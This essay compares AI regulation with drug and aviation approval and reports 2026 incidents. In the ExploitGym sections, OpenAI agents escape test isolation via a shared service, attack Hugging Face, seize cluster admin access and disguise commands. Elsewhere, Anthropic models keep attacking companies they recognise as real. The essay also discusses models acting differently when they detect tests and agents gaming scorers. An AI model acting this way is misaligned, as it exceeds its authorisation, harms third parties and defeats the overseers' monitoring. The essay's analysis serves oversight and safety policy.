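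The second problem is that people change how they use a product. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from reliability in another. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes of wording or format. Developers also keep connecting models to new tools, and tests of a chatbot reveal little about the same model with access to laboratory equipment.

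The third problem, which has no counterpart in medicine, is that a language model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked them correctly 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. These figures are for 2025 models, and the 13 per cent excludes any cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so.

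If a model behaves well whenever it spots a test, the tests it spots are worthless as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose that it spots a share q of them. The limit then becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − q))

If the model spots 90 per cent of the tests (q = 90 per cent), only 100,000 of a million clean prompts count as evidence, and the number of possible failures a day rises from 3,000 to 30,000. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests the model failed to spot are typical of real use.

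Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to tell whether a safety measure works. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions a result from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which a new kind of training cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly working against its instructions, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. OpenAI and Apollo cautioned that the training had also made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, which could account for some of the drop.

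Car regulators have faced a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleanly during them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. Developers can similarly check a model they host by sampling real conversations, but only after release, and they can't do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

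### A proposal for statistical certification

Some researchers think regulators should still require a numerical limit on failures. Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed a two-stage process in April 2026. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to show by statistical testing that the system stays below that rate, and repeat the test after every material update. The tester would not need access to the model's weights.

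The first stage is more valuable because it forces somebody accountable to say how much risk is acceptable, which developers now mostly decide for themselves. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) made the related point that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful.

The second stage promises too much. In the paper's example, an automatic braking system must fail less than once in a billion hours, and the developer can work out the necessary sample from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl don't give the answer. Measuring a failure rate to within one in a billion, with 99 per cent confidence, takes about

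ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests

At a billion tests a second, that would take more than 70 years. The method is meant to save effort by measuring the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer, assuming that these scores follow a bell curve, and estimating the chance of a failure from the curve's tail. In one check on a language model, the estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is impressive for many purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

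Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the certificate wouldn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and that language models often break the bell-curve assumption. The method suits a camera that has to recognise pedestrians in glare, but it leaves out most of what worries people about the misuse of a general-purpose chatbot.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes test results and the developer's explanation of why the design should be safe, what could go wrong and what will happen if it does. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, and other hazardous industries followed. Since 2024, researchers have drafted safety cases for AI models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. In a typical draft, the researchers argue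 that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe or that the developer's controls would prevent one.

Feakins and colleagues, safety specialists at the University of York, argue that these drafts have the name but lack much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until the product retires. AI developers tend to write theirs when the model is finished, and their argument is essentially that tests found nothing wrong. Nobody accepts an aircraft engine on that basis. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests confirm those decisions.

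On this view, a developer starts at the top of the hierarchy of controls by eliminating the hazard if it can. It then reduces the remaining risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a named person accepts what is left. The example given for this approach doesn't follow this order very well. In one sentence, it rules out removing knowledge of weapons from the training data, on the grounds that the data is too large to clean completely, and then moves on to two kinds of training that make the model refuse. *Deep Ignorance* had already reported filtering such data with less than 1 per cent extra computation. Two layers of refusal training in the same weights are also unlikely to fail independently.

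Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A person whose job is to argue that a product is safe tends to conclude that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases can become this kind of paperwork, but think developers can fix this by tying them to real decisions during development.

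In September 2026, OpenAI published a statement on making safety cases before training continues, a step towards earlier safety decisions. At that stage the developer can still change the data or the training method, and the model may already be able to do harm during testing. But a safety case can stop a training run only if someone who doesn't benefit from continuing the run has the power to reject the case.

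### Stating the limit in advance

Russell's demand combines parts of both proposals. Like Levy and Perl, he wants explicit limits before release and puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the nuclear calculation he admires starts from the failure rates of parts that engineers understand. Nobody can yet do that calculation for a language model, because nobody can divide its weights into parts with known failure rates. If a law set the limit at "one in a billion", regulators could not tell which models complied.

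A more modest limit would be enforceable. A regulator could ask for evidence that a model accidentally gives a harmful answer less than once in 10,000 uses of a particular kind, as the nuclear guidelines did, and require separate protection where that isn't good enough. For deliberate misuse, it could rate models as safes are rated, by their resistance to attack rather than their failure rate. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack by experts with power tools. A model could be rated by the hours that skilled testers needed to extract dangerous help, or by the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a capability its developer had removed. Unlike a safe's rating, a model's would have to lapse as soon as anyone published a working jailbreak.

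## AI incidents before release, and the limits of recall

Testing a product before it goes on sale protects the public only if the product does little harm before then. That is true of a safe in a factory and mostly true of a medicine in a laboratory. Some researchers warned early on that AI models would be different. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

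### Objections to testing at the point of sale

Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objected to a type of policy he often encountered, in which a developer builds a system, evaluators test it, and it is then either sold or sent back for more work. One problem is that a system's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. He cited a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it. In another experiment, digital organisms evolved to recognise the environment where a researcher measured how fast they copied themselves, and stopped copying there.

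Korzekwa's other objection was that an AI system can cause harm while it is still in development. Under product regulation, only products that have passed a test gain influence, but a capable AI system might do so without passing, for example by reaching the internet from its test environment. Its developer might not notice. In 2023 this was mostly a forecast. Korzekwa also said he was not an expert on real product regulation, and he thought such rules could still be part of a good policy.

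In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, added two dangers that don't require a model to escape. Thieves could steal a model's weights, and a developer's own staff could misuse a model nobody outside the company had heard of. Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can take a model offline, but someone can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. METR accepted that tests before release prevent many harms, but it wanted developers also to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, secure the weights, and disclose what their unreleased models can do.

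*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls on governments to decide which systems are too dangerous to build and to require safety guarantees before training starts. Developers would struggle to comply, since they can't yet give such guarantees for models that already exist.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret code called a flag. The company started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each ran in its own virtual computer without internet access. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal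 research model the company did not intend to release.

The virtual computers shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents discovered that they could use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate,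 three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

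This confirms Korzekwa's claim that harm can come before release, without a customer or a malicious user. It is weaker evidence that AI systems seek influence for its own sake, because the attack grew out of a test. Some agents did collect access and passwords that helped the group but not their own tasks. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

A model without hacking skills could not have done this. A developer that had filtered out those skills would still run such a test to check that the filtering worked, but a containment failure would be much less dangerous. The containment failed at the one service all the virtual computers shared, which an aviation engineer would have treated as a possible single point of failure.

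OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it said none covered these tests because it had concentrated them on training runs and internal use, which it considered the greatest risks. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale.

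Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed the package service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

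In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The result supports the view that safety depends on the system around a model, but it also means a developer needs such a system in its laboratory.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, had left the internet connected. The models therefore didn't have to escape the test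 environment to reach those systems.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The model identified the company as real in its reasoning but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

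Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped. It revised that assessment in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had originally stopped, also continued in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck. Anthropic now says that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

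The July account relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and Anthropic published it within a week of finding the incidents. Publishing quickly was reasonable because the affected organisations needed to know, but a company's first explanation of an accident shouldn't be treated as final.

Removing advanced hacking knowledge would probably not have prevented these break-ins, because the models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, which overlap heavily with ordinary knowledge of computers. But Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the test environment's configuration.

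Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. But another kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim that the internet was simulated as true. It would have repeated the model's mistake, so it was not an independent safeguard.

Some tests also can't be run in isolation. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

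### Pauses in training

Both companies then stopped some of their work. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests by outside partners and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Similarly, in February of that year it had discarded three days of training after finding signs that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for faults such as being broken or rewarding cheating.

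To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating or could be cheated. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies. Anthropic's released models did not go as far. The experiment suggests that developers can prevent some of this behaviour by repairing the training tasks, without removing or containing a capability.

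OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of agents to attack its new test environments and fixing the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and testing into offline environments.

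By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October METR and Redwood had reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

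These incidents refute the assumption that models do no harm before release, but they don't show how often it happens. Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs had an open internet connection, so the six runs with incidents can't be treated as a rate of about 1 in 23,500. The tests were also unusual because the models were instructed to attack something and the normal safeguards were left out. On the other hand, companies find only the incidents they look for, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

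### Permission before the first dose and the first flight

Defenders of the comparison with medicines and aircraft can reply that Korzekwa described product regulation too narrowly, because companies in both industries need permission long before they sell anything.

In the United States, a company must submit an investigational new drug application to the FDA before first testing a new drug in people. The application contains the results of animal studies, a description of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA blocks it with a clinical hold, which the agency can also impose later. An ethics board must also approve the trial. The first trial typically involves 20 to 80 people, and later ones are larger.

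A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a trial is safe. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, one about every ten minutes. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals, and the British regulator had approved the trial. All six volunteers suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. European regulators later advised companies to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next, so that fewer people are harmed if a drug predicted to be safe turns out not to be.

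Aviation has a similar arrangement for prototypes. A prototype can't have an ordinary airworthiness certificate, because its manufacturer has not yet shown that it meets the standards. The FAA can instead issue an experimental certificate, which doesn't allow the aircraft to carry paying passengers. Test flights must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with little air traffic, and pilots work up to higher speeds and more demanding manoeuvres.

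Both rules apply as soon as a product could hurt someone, whether or not the company plans to sell it. This matters for AI because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a law that covered only models meant for release would not have applied to it.

For a model, the equivalent point might be the first time a developer lets it act through software tools. Before then, the developer would have to predict what the model could do, show that the test environment was sealed, arrange to monitor the run live, and name someone who could stop it. The companies adopted some of these measures after July. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test and confirm that the tasks are solvable. It also wants testers to tell models not to use the internet, rather than say that they have no access. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of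 the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But the companies still decide for themselves whether a run can start or restart.

Training is harder to license than a drug trial, partly because a drug can be tested on animals first, while a model can't be tested before it is trained. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models, but a larger one may have abilities that the smaller ones lack. A developer also runs far more experiments than a regulator could approve individually. It would be more practical to license the facility and its procedures, as governments do for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. METR makes the same comparison. A laboratory licence suits AI better than a flight permit in one respect, because it can also require protection against theft.

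### Withdrawing a medicine, an aircraft or a model

When a medicine turns out to be contaminated, the manufacturer can use batch numbers to trace it through wholesalers and pharmacies. The FDA can request a recall but can't order one for most drugs, so it relies on the company's cooperation and the threat of penalties. Recalls are slow, and some patients will already have taken the medicine.

Regulators can stop a fleet of aircraft much faster, as they did with the 737 MAX. In January 2013, after batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within ten days, regulators grounded all 50 of the 787s then in service. They let the 787 fly again in April, although investigators still did not know what had caused the short circuits. The FAA accepted containment of the fault after Boeing had redesigned the battery, enclosed it in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft, and tested the new design.

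A company that hosts its model can withdraw it even faster, because every customer depends on the company's computers. As less drastic measures, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests blocking particular users, limiting how much anyone can use the model, filtering its outputs, or prohibiting high-stakes uses. It recommends arranging alternatives in advance for customers who depend on the model, since a sudden shutdown could cause harm. The FDA had the same concern during the valsartan recall. The paper also warns that a company may hesitate to withdraw a model if its competitors keep theirs on sale.

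The paper acknowledges that these measures are largely unenforceable for open-weight models. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. Publishing weights is more like publishing the recipe for a drug than selling a batch of it. A theft or leak has the same effect as publishing the weights. CFG cites Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread online in 2023 although Meta had meant to share them only with approved researchers.

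Developers cannot recall open-weight models, which strengthens the case for removing dangerous capabilities from them. A drug company can release a medicine on incomplete evidence partly because it can stop selling it if patients become ill. A developer that publishes weights does not have this option, and users can fine-tune away many of its safeguards, so it needs stronger evidence before release than a company that hosts the same model.

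### Reporting accidents and near misses

Recalls and groundings depend on someone reporting a problem. US drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected reactions to a medicine on the market within 15 days. During a trial, they have seven days to report an unexpected reaction that kills a participant or threatens their life, if they suspect the drug caused it. Airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, and the board investigates them independently of the FAA. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes that hurt nobody. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, so pilots have a reason to come forward.

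*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to such systems in aviation and healthcare, which record near misses as well as accidents. The closest public equivalents for AI are much weaker. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a warning that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The monitor is useful as an index of incidents, but the entry is not an investigation of what happened.

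A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But most of the categories it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Hugging Face inquiry is the nearest example so far, but it was much more limited than an NTSB investigation. OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could examine and could redact any non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own response. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged considering whether a harsh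 report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Anthropic has since promised METR wider access, including permission for its employees to share confidential information.

NTSB investigators don't need an invitation, but they usually start work after an accident, whereas reports of near misses can prevent one. When an OpenAI team saw an agent on the internet in late May, OpenAI didn't have to tell anyone outside the company. Agents attacked Hugging Face more than six weeks later.

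## Attempts to regulate AI models like drugs or aircraft

A US drug company needs the government's permission to test a new drug on people, and again to sell it. As of early December 2026, no federal law gave anyone comparable power over AI models, although researchers, members of Congress and a White House official had suggested similar powers. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need approval before releasing a model. China's rules are closer to drug approval, because companies must pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot before launching it, though the main purpose is to control political content.

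### How the FDA approves a drug

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may take the next step. In the United States, a new drug goes through several such steps:

1. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the FDA to test it on people.
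2. In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy, take the drug so that researchers can find a dose they tolerate.
3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first real evidence of whether it works.
4. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment.
5. The company sends the FDA all the results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a proposed label. The agency normally aims to decide within about ten months of accepting the application, or six for a drug that promises a significant improvement.
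6. After approval, the company reports side effects and may have to run further trials.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

The power to demand tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Drug companies run more trials than they otherwise would, and follow the FDA's methods, because they can't sell a drug without the agency's approval. They also have a reason not to mislead the agency, because they expect to bring it other drugs later. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator with a veto would have this leverage over them too. A duty to report results gives a regulator much less leverage. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the results of certain tests to the government, but didn't let anyone block a release because of those results. President Trump revoked the order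 in January 2025.

### How far AI meets the conditions for approval

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and his co-author Carson Ezell argue that drug approval works only because certain conditions hold. In 2024 they thought AI might not meet those conditions yet, but could later.

A regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug molecule is the same for everyone who takes it, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and a company can sell identical weights as two products, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator that approved only the weights would miss the difference between those products, while one that approved each product would have to decide which changes to that product's filters needed a new application.

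*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding this problem by regulating large AI companies instead of individual models, as governments do with banks and insurers. Some bills now define their scope partly by a company's size or revenue. But a bill's definitions can still exclude important cases. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

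The companies that develop the most capable AI models are easy to identify, because training costs so much that only a few well-known firms do it. Developers of open-weight models are harder to identify, because anyone can modify such a model and become the developer of the new version.

Measuring risk is the weakest point. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can detect it and estimate how often it will happen. With AI, regulators may be able to list a possible disaster without being able to give it a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to foresee some disasters at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models to the bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Measurement has improved since 2024, and developers can now report how often a model completes a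 particular kind of cyberattack. But this measures capability, and nobody has a good estimate of how often people will use that capability to cause a catastrophe.

The regulator also has to see the tests. Hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians know when a drug trial is taking place, whereas AI developers run most of their tests in-house. Even drug regulators struggle to keep track of companies after approving their drugs. A study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Regulators who allow a model to be released and require the important studies afterwards can expect similar difficulties.

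AI development is partly visible to outsiders, because a large training run needs a great deal of computing power and electricity, which data-centre operators can measure. But they can't easily tell what a company does with the finished model inside its own buildings. A regulator in Washington also can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. In drug regulation, European regulators moved towards the stricter American approach, and weaker rules abroad did not lower American standards. But a foreign drug maker needs the FDA's permission to sell in the United States, while people there can download a foreign model without a regulator's permission.

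Finally, medicine has institutions that enforce the regulator's decisions. Doctors prescribe, pharmacists dispense, and insurers usually refuse to pay for unapproved products. AI has few comparable institutions, although its small number of large developers makes oversight easier. Regulating AI would also require many more inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

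The FDA itself has faced some of these problems with medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 FDA officials published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency finds their intended use harder to confine, because they accept open-ended questions and can change after release. The agency is considering assessing them the way hospitals assess doctors, and accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers might have to monitor the general-purpose model a device is built on. The discussion paper sets no policy. Still, a new agency could hardly expect full proof for a model with no stated use if the FDA,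 with a century of experience, may have to accept less proof before sale for products limited to medicine.

### Proving benefit as well as safety

In *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop discuss their report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which proposes ways to adapt the FDA's methods to AI. The regulator would talk to developers throughout a model's development, have wide access to information, and scrutinise riskier or newer systems more closely. Before release, developers would test the model in a closed environment and let the regulator observe. After release, they would have to report harmful events.

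Stein and Dunlop would also put the burden of proof on the developer. Dunlop contrasted the FDA with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had been promised early access to models but had to find the dangers itself. If its testers found nothing, the developer could go ahead, whereas a drug company would have to show why its product was safe.

They also want developers to prove efficacy, meaning that the product does what it is supposed to do. The AI Now Institute, an American policy group, has made the same demand. The United States has required this proof from drug companies since 1962. Regulators need it to judge safety, because they can't say whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of benefit. Hair loss and vomiting, for example, are acceptable side effects of a cancer drug only because the drug can keep a patient alive.

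Efficacy is hard to define for a product that people use to write letters, repair code and plan holidays. Requiring proof of efficacy would be easier for a single dangerous capability. For example, developers say models that find software flaws help defenders more than attackers. A regulator could ask for evidence, such as how many of those flaws the developers' customers repaired before anyone exploited them. A company that couldn't show a benefit from advanced virology capabilities would have little reason to leave them in a public model.

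Stein conceded that the FDA's approach works mainly for dangers that show up in trials, and that a regulator working closely with an industry may lose its independence. The FDA has about 18,000 staff and took about a century to develop, so he and Dunlop wanted governments to start soon with a smaller version.

### US policy from 2023 to the summer of 2026

In May 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to a Senate subcommittee. It would weigh the risks and benefits of AI systems before companies deployed them on a large scale. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency for the most powerful models. That September, two senators published a framework that included licensing, but Congress did not enact it.

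The idea returned in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find software flaws. In early May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that the administration was considering vetting models the way the FDA vets drugs. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), the White House invited executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, but he postponed the signing that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

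The leaked draft was much milder than either man's description. Companies could choose to give the government access to a model for 90 days before launch, and under one clause the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. Görgen also objects that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have done the testing in secret. The FDA, by contrast, makes its rules after public comment, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court.

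Trump signed an order on 2 June. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order told agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. This order too ruled out any licence requirement.

Ten days later, the government used export controls to stop two models anyway, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that access returned the next day. In July Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that there would be no FDA for AI. That accurately described the law, but the government can already take a model off the market under export rules, which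 gives it part of the FDA's power without the FDA's published standards.

### Proposals since the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a series of bills. In September Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and continued to favour voluntary measures. At the end of the month he and the heads of six companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls and hire outside auditors. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. The name follows an executive order, cited by the FDA, that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the new body had told companies to report incidents.

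Members of Congress proposed stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals under consideration at the start of December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Other proposals would let the NSA or a judge decide whether to block a model.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | Who could stop it, and when |
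|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, which would have to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a government licence | The commerce secretary, in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
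| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, if the developer doesn't follow the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising, in effect, what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would go further in one respect by having evaluators test models before companies used them internally. That would cover the period in which OpenAI's agents caused damage. But most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which is a long time in this industry.

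None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 31 Republicans in the House (if the majority stays at 259) and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

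### The cost of delay

Critics of approval regulation argue that patients die waiting for good drugs as well as from taking bad ones. Their best-known example is beta blockers, which slow the heart. In the 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that many useful drugs reached patients years later in the United States than in Britain. He estimated that a beta blocker called practolol could save about 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA did not approve any beta blocker to prevent deaths after a heart attack until 1981. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after companies had to prove that their drugs worked.

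Officials have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. If they approve a drug that kills people, journalists and Congress will ask who was responsible, but people who die because a drug is still under review usually never learn that it could have saved them.

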